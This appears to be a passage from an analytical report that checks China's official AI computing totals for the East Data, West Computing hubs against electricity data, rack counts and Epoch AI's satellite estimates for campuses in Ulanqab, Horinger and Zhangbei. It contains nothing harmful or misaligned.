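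The index is a composite score, so a province can score well without having the most chips. Irene and Nick nevertheless treat it as a list of where China's chips are. At the index's launch, CAICT's vice-president Wei Liang said that a region's digital competitiveness now depends on computing power, storage, networks and AI models developing together, according to Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好* (2025). The components of the 2026 edition are computing power, storage, networks and environment, according to the engineer Wu Hequan, quoted by Mi Yanze and Song Ping (2026) in *河北智算，全国第一！*.

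The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) ranks the province second on the overall index, with 88,290 petaflops at the end of 2025. Inner Mongolia already had 94,000 petaflops a year earlier. Jiangsu is third on Irene and Nick's list, so their order may come from CAICT's separate sub-index for computing power, which is also a score.

They also infer from the list that the western data centres mainly serve the sparse local population, but officials there report substantial demand from elsewhere. *算力网建设为中国西部撑起数字未来* (Xiang Dingjie, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the users of Guizhou's data centres are outside the province. In *算力规模全国第一后* (Inner Mongolia News, 2026), a deputy mayor of Ulanqab says that 65,000 of the city's 165,000 petaflops spilled over from Beijing.

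CAICT also ranks cities, which may be more useful for comparing the official map with closeness to Beijing. Zhao Haijun (2026) reports in *走马京津冀 探寻算力源* that Langfang and Zhangjiakou ranked first and second in the country on computing power alone for two years running. Zhangjiakou is an official cluster. Langfang, which lies between Beijing and Tianjin, is inside the hub but outside the cluster. A Langfang official described the city's appeal as research in Beijing and computing in Langfang.

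The 2026 edition, which CAICT released in Langfang in September, still showed the strongest computing regions in the east. It reported that Hebei had 556,100 petaflops of intelligent computing and 2.5 million standard racks in use, both the highest in China. Mi and Song name Hebei, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing as the five strongest places overall.

### The hubs' share of the country

In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration said that the eight hubs accounted for more than 60% of new computing capacity, China Daily (2025) reported. If so, they had already reached the government's target for the end of the year. The official also gave the hubs' intelligent computing capacity as 620,000 petaflops. Huanqiu reported a national figure of 788,000 for June, which would put the hubs' share of existing AI capacity at 79%.

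An older pair of totals gives nearly the same share. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how China uses its AI computing centres, reports that the hubs had 215,500 petaflops of computing power of all kinds in early 2025. The industry ministry's total for the whole country was 280,000 petaflops at the end of 2024, according to the Fujian government (2025), so the hubs had about 77% of the national total.

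The agreement on shares is reassuring, but the totals are inconsistent. According to CAICT, intelligent computing made up 80.8% of the hubs' capacity in early 2025, or about 174,000 petaflops. That is nearly twice the 90,000 the ministry had counted for the whole country a few months earlier, and less than a third of what the hubs supposedly had by August.

The most likely explanation for the gap is a difference in numerical precision. CAICT's figure of 788,000 petaflops is for 16-bit calculations, while the ministry's 90,000 may be for 32-bit calculations, which AI chips perform much more slowly. *Inner Mongolia leads way in green computing, data storage* (Li and Yuan, 2025) cites a figure from the market research firm IDC of 725,300 petaflops for China's intelligent computing in 2024, which fits the 16-bit series. Treating the ministry's and CAICT's figures as a single series would make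 it appear that China's AI capacity grew almost ninefold in six months.

The share of nearly four fifths includes the eastern hubs, so it is also a poor measure of the interior's capacity. Provincial totals are a better one. At the end of 2025 China had 1.59 million petaflops of intelligent computing at 16-bit precision, according to National Data Administration figures reported in *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao Kang, 2026). Inner Mongolia had 237,000 petaflops and Guizhou just over 150,000, together about 24% of the national figure. Hebei, in the east, had 337,100, or 21%. These percentages assume that the provinces also used 16-bit figures, and the two interior totals include a little ordinary computing.

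### Capacity in the interior hubs

The latest provincial and city totals are below. Hebei's covers intelligent computing only, while the others cover all kinds.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Petaflops | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei | June | 556,100 | 2.5 million in use |
| Inner Mongolia | August | 363,000 | not given |
| Horinger | August | 150,000 | not given |
| Ulanqab | October | 190,000 | 720,000 built, 460,000 running |
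| Qingyang, Gansu | October | 306,000 | over 110,000 running |
| Guizhou | October | 179,000 | not given |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | October | not given | over 230,000 |

Inner Mongolia had 94,000 petaflops of computing capacity at the end of 2024, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph calculates in *世界算力竞逐，内蒙古何以崛起？* (2026) that this nearly quadrupled in under two years. Guizhou's growth has slowed. Its capacity almost tripled in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026), but grew by only about a fifth in the first ten months of 2026.

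In August, about nine-tenths of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity was in two places, Horinger (150,000 petaflops) and Ulanqab (172,000), according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Ulanqab had reached 190,000 petaflops by October, Zhang reports from the city.

The Horinger figure is uncertain. In the same week of August, Liu Xuqiang (2026), in *北方“双子星”，撑起“算力第一大省”？*, put it at 125,000 petaflops for the middle of the year, while a Horinger official told Inner Mongolia News that it was 150,000. The higher figure plus Ulanqab's 165,000 at that time equals exactly 315,000, the total for all of Inner Mongolia, leaving none for the region's other data centres. One possible cause is double counting, since part of Ulanqab formally belongs to the Horinger cluster.

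Inner Mongolia and Hebei both claim to rank first in China for computing capacity. Inner Mongolia based its claim on 297,000 petaflops of intelligent computing in mid-2026, when Hebei was reporting 556,100. Hebei's total from six months earlier was also higher than Inner Mongolia's mid-2026 figure. Inner Mongolia's claim is wrong unless the two regions count different things.

Caixin Global says Ulanqab has overtaken Zhangjiakou as the country's largest base for intelligent computing. Yet Zhangjiakou had 900,000 standard racks in operation by the end of March 2026 (Hebei Daily, 2026, *河北省推动算力优势向产业优势转化*), about twice as many as Ulanqab was running in October. Both could be true if more of Zhangjiakou's racks hold ordinary servers. Either way, Zhangjiakou remains a very large alternative to Inner Mongolia for a Beijing company that wants to stay inside an official cluster.

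Qingyang's reported total of 306,000 petaflops is the hardest to believe. At 2.5 kilowatts each, its 110,000 standard racks have 275 megawatts of IT power. On ChinaTalk's estimates, that could run Nvidia H200s with a total capacity of about 156,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, or Huawei chips with 88,000. Counting 8-bit calculations would roughly double the Nvidia figure, bringing it close to the reported total. Otherwise, the city would need much more efficient chips than the H200, or its total must include equipment outside the 110,000 racks. That number of racks is also well short of the 150,000 that Qingyang had hoped to add by the end of 2023.

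### Checking the totals against electricity

Electricity use is a good check on these claims because a grid company meters it and a customer pays for it. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). That is an average of 490 megawatts. The city's statistics bureau recorded roughly 4 billion kWh for internet data services in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 megawatts.

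These averages limit how many AI chips the city could have been running. If all 920 megawatts had gone to H200s at full power, the chips would have provided about 520,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision. Huawei's chips would have provided about 295,000. The limit is loose, because chips rarely draw full power and a site could hold more of them if they were often idle. Ulanqab's claim of 172,000 petaflops is well below both figures. That capacity would need between 300 and 540 megawatts at full power, which leaves plenty for cooling, storage and ordinary cloud servers.

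The rack count is also consistent with electricity use. If Zhang's 460,000 running racks are standard ones, they have an IT capacity of 1,150 megawatts. Xinhua cites a forecast of 9 billion kWh for Ulanqab in 2026, so the second half of the year should use about 5 billion, an average of 1,130 megawatts. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the computers' own consumption, the computers would be drawing about 940 megawatts, which is 82% of the racks' capacity and more than racks full of idle equipment would use.

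The speed of the increase is more doubtful. Caixin Global reports 85.2% growth in the first half of 2026, implying consumption of about 2.16 billion kWh in the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from Xinhua's 4.3 billion leaves 2.14 billion for the second half, so consumption would have stayed flat through a year in which Ulanqab planned to expand from 68,000 to 120,000 petaflops. Much of the new equipment may have started up around the new year. But it seems at least as likely that "the computing industry" and "internet data services" cover different sites, in which case the jump from 490 to 920 megawatts partly reflects the difference in coverage.

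The electricity figures fit Horinger's stated capacity much less well than Ulanqab's. The whole computing sector on the western Inner Mongolian grid used 4.8 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, according to Inner Mongolia News. Subtracting Ulanqab's 4 billion leaves 0.8 billion for Horinger and everyone else, an average of about 184 megawatts. At full power, Horinger's 150,000 petaflops would need 264 megawatts if supplied by H200s, or nearly 470 if supplied by Huawei's chips. H200s running at 60% load would just about fit within the 184 megawatts, but only if the banks and telecoms companies with data centres there used almost nothing.

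China Mobile, one of those telecoms companies, paid about 290 million yuan for electricity at its Hohhot centre in 2025, according to a city press release reported by The Next Web. At the release's price of 0.36 yuan per kWh, the centre drew an average of 92 megawatts, half of the remainder. Li and Yuan credited it with 6,700 petaflops in 2025. Unless the centre has expanded enormously, most of Horinger's claimed capacity would have to run on the other 92 megawatts, which isn't possible with H200s at 16-bit precision.

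The grid's total may leave out wind power that some sites in Hohhot get over a dedicated line, which could explain part of the gap. On this evidence, much of Horinger's petaflop capacity is probably idle, not yet switched on, or counted at a lower precision, although The Next Web describes it as already running.

Electricity figures can't show whether Ulanqab's data centres are used for training. CAICT's example of a large training run is Meta's Llama 3, which used about 16,000 H100 chips for 54 days. At roughly 1.76 kilowatts per chip, including its share of power for the rest of the server and the building, such a run would use about 37 million kWh, less than 1% of what Ulanqab's data centres used in six months. A run ten times larger would use about 9%. Ulanqab has enough power to host several frontier developers at once, but their presence would make little difference to its total consumption.

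### How full the centres are

Utilisation can mean the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of the time that equipment is working, or the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. CAICT regards 40 to 50% of peak speed as a good result for a training cluster. Even a cluster that trained continuously without a fault would therefore show only about half utilisation by that measure, so a low percentage isn't necessarily evidence of waste.

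Some interior centres have stood mostly empty. Irene and Nick cite a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily about an intelligent computing centre more than 20 km outside a western city. Equipment filled less than half of its racks, and use of that equipment was below 30%. If both figures refer to the same capacity, the centre was doing less than 15% of the work it had room for. The newspaper counted nearly 150 intelligent computing centres in operation across China by late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction, and it criticised construction that no longer matched demand.

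This centre was small, though. It cost just over 30 million yuan a year to run, about a tenth of what China Mobile's Hohhot centre spends on electricity alone. CAICT's study found that use varied widely between centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned investment platforms in particular needed improvement.

Those centres were probably never candidates for frontier training. CAICT estimates that training a foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of at least ten thousand high-end chips, while a centre of around 100 petaflops is enough to adapt a small model to a particular industry. It found that most of China's intelligent computing centres concentrate on adapting models in this way. An empty 100-petaflop centre in a western city is therefore poor evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek would avoid a site with a hundred thousand chips in Ulanqab, though it is a good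 reason to doubt the local government's judgement.

Sources also disagree about what kind of computing equipment the interior's data centers hold. Tao (2025) wrote in *China's AI compute centers*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, that many western sites still concentrated on general-purpose computing and storage. In March 2026, a trade newspaper cited by Irene and Nick made a similar complaint about some western hubs. But officials put intelligent computing at over 90% of capacity in Ulanqab and over 98% in Guizhou.

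These descriptions can all be accurate, because an AI chip does as many calculations per second as hundreds of ordinary processors. A data centre could fill nine tenths of its racks with storage and ordinary servers and the rest with AI chips, and still report that nearly all its petaflops were intelligent computing. The official percentage therefore shows very little about how a data centre uses most of its floor space or electricity.

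The average had improved by late 2025, according to official figures. *《中国绿色智算指数(庆阳指数)》发布* (Cui Shuang, 2025) says the state research institute CCID reported that intelligent computing centres had filled more than 60% of their racks on average. This matches the government's 60% target for all data centres. CCID released the figure in an index named after Qingyang, at an industry conference where the audience was likely to welcome it.

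Individual centres near Beijing report higher rates. A China Unicom park with 47,200 racks in Huailai, a county in the Zhangjiakou cluster, was at least 78% used in August 2026, according to Zhao. A smaller centre in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei, had filled 72% of its 2,214 racks, according to the second part of Zhao's report. Hebei Daily gives a rate of over 95% for a public AI computing centre in Langfang. All three figures come from operators or local officials who were showing journalists around and had no reason to choose a little-used centre.

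### Where demand caught up in 2026

China's AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day by March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase, according to official figures cited by The Next Web. But processing tokens for users is inference, so this growth could have used many chips without any increase in training.

CAICT describes how this happened at a small centre in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei province. In February 2025 the centre began running DeepSeek's models for local customers, and within three months of opening it had filled more than 80% of its capacity. The Shijiazhuang centre now sells access to models from four frontier developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, though they may not have trained any models there.

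Ulanqab has the strongest evidence of real demand among the interior hubs. Its electricity use matches its running racks, and Alibaba Cloud, which operates nearly half of the city's data centres, told Caixin Global that it ran short of capacity after demand surged in late 2023. About 260,000 of the racks Zhang counted, or 36% of those built, were not yet running in October. The city has 22 projects under construction, so many of these racks are probably waiting for chips or power connections rather than customers, but the published figures don't separate the two.

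Guizhou claims the highest rate of all. Guizhou Daily (2026), in *算力向西 活力奔涌*, reports that more than 96% of the province's computing power is in use, but does not explain how this was measured. If it means that chips across 40 data centres are working 96% of the time, the figure is implausibly high, since equipment needs maintenance and customers come and go. More likely, it means that customers have rented 96% of the capacity, whether or not they are using it. Guizhou also subsidises some customers through a provincial company, which has given more than 138 million yuan in computing vouchers to some 270 organisations, mostly from outside the province.

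Xiang adds that the training of Kimi (Moonshot's model), DeepSeek and Huawei's Pangu drew on Guizhou's computing power. This is the most direct official claim that frontier training has taken place in an interior hub, but it omits the model versions, sites, dates and amount of computing. It would be true whether a developer trained its main model in Guizhou or only rented some chips there for a few experiments.

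Officials in Hohhot don't treat the problem as solved. *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (Zheng Xingyu and Mou Wenbo, 2026), a June article in the national statistics bureau's newspaper, said the city still needed a breakthrough in utilisation and in moving work between regions. That fits the low electricity use around Horinger. The growth in racks in Qingyang and Zhongwei shows that companies are building there, but there are no comparable figures for electricity or use to show how busy those racks are.

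Some inland areas are also now competing for inference, which the original plan assigned to hubs with many users. Ulanqab has a three-year plan to become a "capital of tokens", and the projects signed in Hohhot in August included "token factories", data centres that sell the output of finished models. The general manager of Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide still describes training as moving west and inference as moving east. But if the local governments succeed, a full data centre in Inner Mongolia will be weaker evidence of training than it was when such centres were suited mainly to training.

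### Gaps in what the state counts

The state's questionnaire helps explain why the published figures don't separate training from inference. In 2025 three national agencies ordered a census of computing capacity as of 31 March. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2025), in *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知*, told local companies to report their investment, computing capacity, share of racks filled, number of chips, proportion of Chinese-made chips, design efficiency and green power, but not what the chips were used for. Operators might not know anyway, since a customer renting a cluster can train on it one week and answer users with it the next.

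State media often fill this gap with anecdotes. *算力资源，这样互通共享* (People's Daily, 2026) opens with an engineer at an unnamed start-up in Zhongguancun who starts training a 100-billion-parameter model while wind turbines turn in Zhangbei. Hebei Daily describes an unnamed research team in Beijing sending a training job to a computing centre in Yanjiao, just across the provincial border. Such jobs surely happen, but CAICT estimates that 90% of training work is adapting existing models for particular uses. A training job in Hebei or Guizhou is therefore much more likely to come from a company adapting someone else's model than from a frontier developer making a new one.

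The count of large clusters is the closest thing to a useful official number. Gao reports that China had built 42 clusters of at least ten thousand AI chips by the end of 2025. By CAICT's standard, these are the sites where frontier models could be trained, so a list of their locations would be more useful than all the provincial petaflop totals combined. But clusters with the same number of chips can differ greatly in computing power. According to Zhao, China Telecom's cluster in Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, has ten thousand Chinese chips and provides about 3,760 petaflops at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s would provide about 10,000.

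Wuqing's capacity figure is unusual among those for individual sites because it is published with its numerical precision. None of the 2026 totals for Inner Mongolia, Ulanqab, Horinger, Qingyang or Guizhou is, so they may not be comparable. Li and Yuan report that one Horinger centre has 20,000 petaflops on 672 racks. That is three times their figure for China Mobile's centre nearby, which they describe as the largest of its kind run by a telecoms company. The smaller operator may have more chips, or it may be quoting its capacity at a lower precision, which gives a higher figure.

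Local officials have good reasons to choose the figure that makes them look better. First place in the rankings attracts investors, and Langfang's government has publicly set a goal of winning CAICT's city ranking for a third straight time. In its census notice, Shanghai's commission warned companies against false returns, which suggests that it saw some risk of misreporting. It also made companies responsible for their own data, so the census depended on what they chose to declare.

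Hebei's latest total deserves some of the same suspicion as Qingyang's. In the first half of 2026 the province added 219,000 petaflops but only 108,000 standard racks, or about two petaflops for each new rack. A rack could provide about 1.4 petaflops with H200s and 0.8 with Huawei's chips, based on ChinaTalk's figures. Hebei may have replaced old servers with AI chips in some of the 2.4 million racks it already had, which is quite likely because it has so many older data centres. If it instead changed the numerical precision at which it counts petaflops, its lead over Inner Mongolia would shrink, though Hebei was already ahead before the jump.

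## What satellite images and project databases show

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public directory of AI data centres, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much computing each site can support. These estimates are a partly independent check on the totals for Inner Mongolia, because officials can choose which petaflops to count but a company can't easily hide a large data centre's cooling equipment. The images also give rough dates for when each building started up, but they can't show what the chips are computing.

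### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually hear of a site through the news, company announcements or social media, and then look for it in satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. They recognise an AI data centre by its outdoor cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its substation, which in China is often indoors. The cooling is the most useful clue, because almost all the power the chips draw turns into heat that has to leave the building. A rack of recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

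The researchers estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The model's inputs are the unit's type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. They multiply the result by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the site's IT power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers, almost exactly what the water flow in the site's permit implies.

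Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it puts at 221 megawatts, that range is about 160 to 310 megawatts. The errors may be larger, because Epoch tuned and tested its model on the same reference data. It can also misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

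Images of the roof don't show which chips are inside, so unless a company has disclosed the type, the researchers infer it from what the owner could have bought, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale. They divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. They then multiply that number by the chip's peak 8-bit speed to get the site's capacity, which they convert to H100-equivalents.

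In the United States, permits for backup generators often provide a second estimate of a site's power. For the Chinese campuses below, Epoch AI relies on images, its cooling model and assumptions about chips, plus some company disclosures for one campus. Its cost figures add no further evidence because it calculates them from its power estimates, assuming $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power regardless of the chips used. Its $8.4 billion figure for one Ulanqab campus comes from multiplying 221 megawatts by that rate. At ChinaTalk's prices for buildings and Huawei chips, the same campus would cost less than half as much.

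### Three campuses in the north

The estimates below are from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), and its entry for the Ulanqab campus of VNET, a company that builds and rents out data centres.

| Campus | Hub | IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated chips | Likely user | Evidence of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C | ByteDance (speculative) | VNET mentions training-related requests |
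| Huawei, Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | None named | Servers designed for both training and inference |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | Alibaba (likely) | None |

VNET's contractors began clearing land in March 2024, around the time the company announced its agreement with the city. Epoch AI estimates that the first building opened in July 2025 and that four were running by December. It projects that the site will reach 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027.

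The opening dates are partly guesswork. The researchers assumed that each building started operating three months after workers finished the structure, although by March 2026 they judged from an image that all four were running. Ulanqab's electricity use supports the timing. It rose from 490 to 920 megawatts in early 2026, which could have come from new equipment or from a change in the sites counted. By Epoch AI's dates, VNET added 183 megawatts of IT power in November and December 2025. With cooling, and at the 60 to 80% average load typical of large AI sites, that would explain between a third and a half of the increase, so at least a good part of it probably came from new equipment.

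ByteDance's link to the campus is much less certain. Epoch AI labels it "speculative", a weaker grade than the "likely" it gives Alibaba at Zhangbei. VNET has described the campus as oriented towards large language models and as handling requests related to training. This is the most direct evidence of training at any of the three campuses, but VNET is a landlord with space to rent, and it names neither a customer nor a model. Adapting an existing model for a particular industry would also count as a training-related request.

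By November, Epoch AI had cut its early September estimates of computing capacity and power at Huawei's Horinger campus by about 30%. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, gives the September figures as 117,000 H100-equivalents and 242 megawatts. Those figures used the same three-month rule as the VNET estimate. For the later estimate, the researchers looked for signs that the cooling was running, such as water vapour or coloured fringes on the fans. The fringes appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the spinning blades move between them.

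On this evidence, one building that had supposedly opened in July 2025 wasn't fully running until May 2026. Another, previously dated to February 2026, is now expected to open in late December. If VNET's buildings had taken as long to fit out, three of the four would not have opened until the second half of 2026, but the city's electricity use makes a delay that long unlikely.

The Horinger estimate also depends partly on an official statistic, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger New Area, about 76%. This probably explains why *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a higher figure of up to 286 megawatts for AI. Multiplying that figure by 76% gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly what the directory projects once the next building opens. The estimate is too low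 if Huawei fills its buildings faster than its neighbours fill theirs.

Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, part of Zhangjiakou, has almost as much power as Huawei's but well under half the computing capacity. At least some of the campus may be older buildings refitted for AI, since Alibaba had opened a data centre in the county by 2016 and Epoch AI describes buildings that have "finished upgrading with new chillers". Three buildings appeared to be running in September 2025. That December, snow lay in some of the fan openings on two of the other three, which suggests that those chillers were off, because warm air would have melted it. The directory counts all six buildings from 3 January 2026 without a later image, so half of its 169-megawatt total rests on the expectation that the other three would start running by then.

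All three developments came after the state launched East Data, West Computing, and all are in its hubs, but their locations don't show why the companies chose them. Ulanqab and Zhangbei are official sites, but they also have cheap power and are near Beijing. Alibaba's headquarters are in Hangzhou, so if it does train at Zhangbei, it isn't to be near them. Huawei has built in both kinds of hub. Epoch AI used a similar building on Huawei's campus in Wuhu, an official cluster in the Yangtze River Delta, to predict how long construction at Horinger would take. The Wuhu building took an estimated 550 days to become fully operational.

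### Why the H20 is better at inference

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States limited the computing speed of the chips it could sell there. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak computing speed but slightly faster memory.

Memory speed matters most when a model is writing an answer. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it uses each one in only a couple of calculations. For a model with 50 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H20 needs about 12.5 milliseconds to read them and about 0.3 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. An H100 does the arithmetic in 0.05 milliseconds but needs 15 milliseconds to read the parameters, so the H20 is slightly faster overall. The H100 is faster when a server answers many users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter several times after reading it.

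Training involves much more of this reuse because thousands of tokens pass through the model together. The chip therefore spends most of its time on arithmetic, and an H20 takes nearly seven times as long as an H100. A developer can make up for this with more chips, but then has to deal with more connections and breakdowns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against judging chips by operations per second alone. Zhangbei is a good example, since its rating of 32,000 H100-equivalents may be about right for training but is probably much too low for inference.

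None of this rules out training at Zhangbei. The site has about 213,000 H20s, according to Globaia's copy of the data. In theory, they could repeat Meta's Llama 3 training run in about 27 days, half the time it originally took. H20s also run Nvidia's usual software, whereas Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Because reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, H20s could also do much of the training for a reasoning model.

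Epoch AI's identification of the chips as H20s is an estimate, and a mistake about the chip type would change the estimated computing capacity far more than miscounting a row of fans. If the same buildings held H100s, they would have about 116,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times as many as with H20s.

### Large enough to train on

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the directory. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and its power at 1,246 megawatts. The three Chinese campuses together have about 45% of its power but 16% of its computing capacity, mainly because their chips deliver much less computing per watt.

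Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That matches an older copy of Epoch AI's directory, which listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The share is 5.5% on the latest figures because the estimate for Colossus 2 has risen while the one for Horinger hasn't changed. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

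These campuses are small by American standards but large enough for a Chinese frontier developer. VNET's chips could repeat the Llama 3 training run in about a week at the same efficiency. All three campuses are also well above CAICT's minimum of ten thousand high-end chips.

But large sites are equally useful for inference. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to TechNode (2026). Z.ai intends its gigawatt-class site, which is already partly running, to support training, according to another TechNode (2026) report. The two sites could look much the same in satellite images. Training tends to draw steady power for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls over the day, but a few images taken months apart can't capture that difference. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents indicating that Horinger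 has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. This is good evidence that the site is for AI, but it doesn't show whether the servers are used for training or inference.

### Checking the official totals

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of VNET's Ulanqab campus at 243,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, or about 122,000 at 16-bit. The official total for Ulanqab was 172,000 petaflops in August 2026 and 190,000 in October. If the city counts at 16-bit precision, the campus would account for 71% of the August total and 64% of the October total.

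That seems too high. VNET's 221 megawatts are less than a fifth of the 1,150 megawatts that Ulanqab's running racks can draw, and Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centres. If it were right, all the other operators together would have only 68,000 petaflops in October, which the same chips could supply with about 125 megawatts. The remaining 800 megawatts or so would have to be mostly storage and ordinary servers.

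The estimate for VNET could be too high. If it overstates the campus's power by a factor of 1.4, the campus has about 87,000 petaflops. ChinaTalk's cost comparison assumes much less computing per megawatt for Huawei systems than Epoch AI assumes, which would give the campus only about 71,000 petaflops. The city could also be undercounting, for instance by leaving out chips that private companies own and haven't reported. The city planned for all of Ulanqab to have 120,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, almost exactly what VNET alone was estimated to have that December.

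Ulanqab is probably using 16-bit figures or something stricter, unless VNET's buildings are far emptier than they look. If the city were inflating its total by counting at 8-bit precision, VNET alone would exceed that total. Even with the lower estimate of its power, VNET would match the whole August figure.

The opening dates also help reconcile Horinger's electricity figures with its claimed computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, the grid's figures left an average of only about 92 megawatts for everyone outside Ulanqab except China Mobile, yet officials were claiming 125,000 petaflops for Horinger by the middle of the year. By Epoch AI's dates, Huawei's campus had 42 megawatts of IT power until May and 87 for the rest of the half-year, an average of 54. Even with cooling added, that average fits within the 92 megawatts. Another 83 megawatts started up in August, too late to affect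 the electricity figures.

Huawei's campus would have supplied only about 41,000 of those 125,000 petaflops. At the same efficiency, the other 84,000 would need around 180 megawatts, several times the power that was left, so much of Horinger's total remains unexplained.

The national figures agree surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. The National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 is 1.59 million petaflops at 16-bit precision, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The 20% gap is small given the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate, which ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The official national total is probably about right, even if some of the local totals are not.

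### What is running and what is planned

Many more data centres are planned for the north than are running there. More than half of China's data-centre pipeline is in the north and northwest, a region that includes Inner Mongolia, according to a study published by the research firm BloombergNEF on 8 September 2026 and reported by Bloomberg in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. The analysts expect the region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centres as the largest source of computing capacity by 2028. By 2030, it could have a third of the country's computing capacity in active use.

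A third of national live capacity would be a large share for a region with, in the analysts' words, "a much smaller operating fleet", though two thirds would still be elsewhere. The forecast implies that the region has very little capacity today. BloombergNEF expects national live capacity to more than double in five years. If it grows from 100 units to 220, a third is about 73. If half of the 120 new units go north, they provide 60 of the 73. The other 13 already exist, so the region's current share is about 13%.

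This low starting point also suggests that the analysts don't count Hebei as part of the north, because the province already has 2.5 million racks in use. If they grouped it with Beijing instead, a Beijing developer that moved its computing to Zhangjiakou, in Hebei, would add to the established centres' share. The forecast would then be a fairly good measure of movement to the interior. It doesn't measure compliance with the official map, however, because its north and northwest region includes places outside the hubs and leaves out the Guizhou hub.

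BloombergNEF attributes the shift mostly to power. It ranks the Yangtze River Delta as China's most competitive region for data centres, based on factors including network connections, land permits and energy, but expects high electricity prices and energy consumption quotas to limit growth there. In some parts of the country, building the grid connection already takes longer than building the data centre. BloombergNEF also says that power-intensive work that can tolerate delay is moving out of the established centres. Training fits that description, but so do storage and some inference, and the study covers all kinds of data centres.

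Some of the capacity in the pipeline may never go live. The Star warns that better network connections in the megacities will keep attracting companies, and that official encouragement could lead to overbuilding in the west. According to BloombergNEF, the new requirement for national approval of large projects is partly meant to prevent this.

Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab shows how easily a planned data centre can be mistaken for a working one. Envision, a green-technology company, announced that the campus had entered operation on 6 August 2026. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) cites the company's figures of 2 gigawatts of planned capacity and room for a million AI chips, and describes China's largest AI computing park as "completed".

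The campus is at an early stage, and the capacity now running appears to be much smaller than announced. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a Galaxy campus, apparently the same one, whose developer has delivered a first 120 megawatts. That is 15% of the 800 megawatts in the article's title and 6% of the 2 gigawatts in Envision's announcement. The 120 megawatts would be too little for the million chips the finished campus could hold. Each chip would get 120 watts, and even an H20 needs nearly 800, including its share of the server.

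Envision hasn't named the chips or the tenants, and public statements about the campus suggest both inference and training. The company advertises the largest token output of any AI data centre in the world and told Global Times that the site offers low latency for online tasks, both of which are selling points for inference. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the AI company SenseTime, discussed the project as a place for training on up to a million chips at once. Tian was explaining why such a cluster needs its own wind farms and power lines, and did not say that anyone had trained a model there.

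The other campuses are further along. VNET's is running about a third of the capacity that Epoch AI projects for 2027, and Huawei's about half of the 351 megawatts projected for early 2028. Both companies' longer-term plans are much vaguer. VNET's campus is part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2036, and one report suggests that Huawei's could grow to 50 buildings. The two campuses now have 391 megawatts in total, and adding these plans to that figure would make Inner Mongolia look many times more important than it is.

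### Which sites are easiest to find

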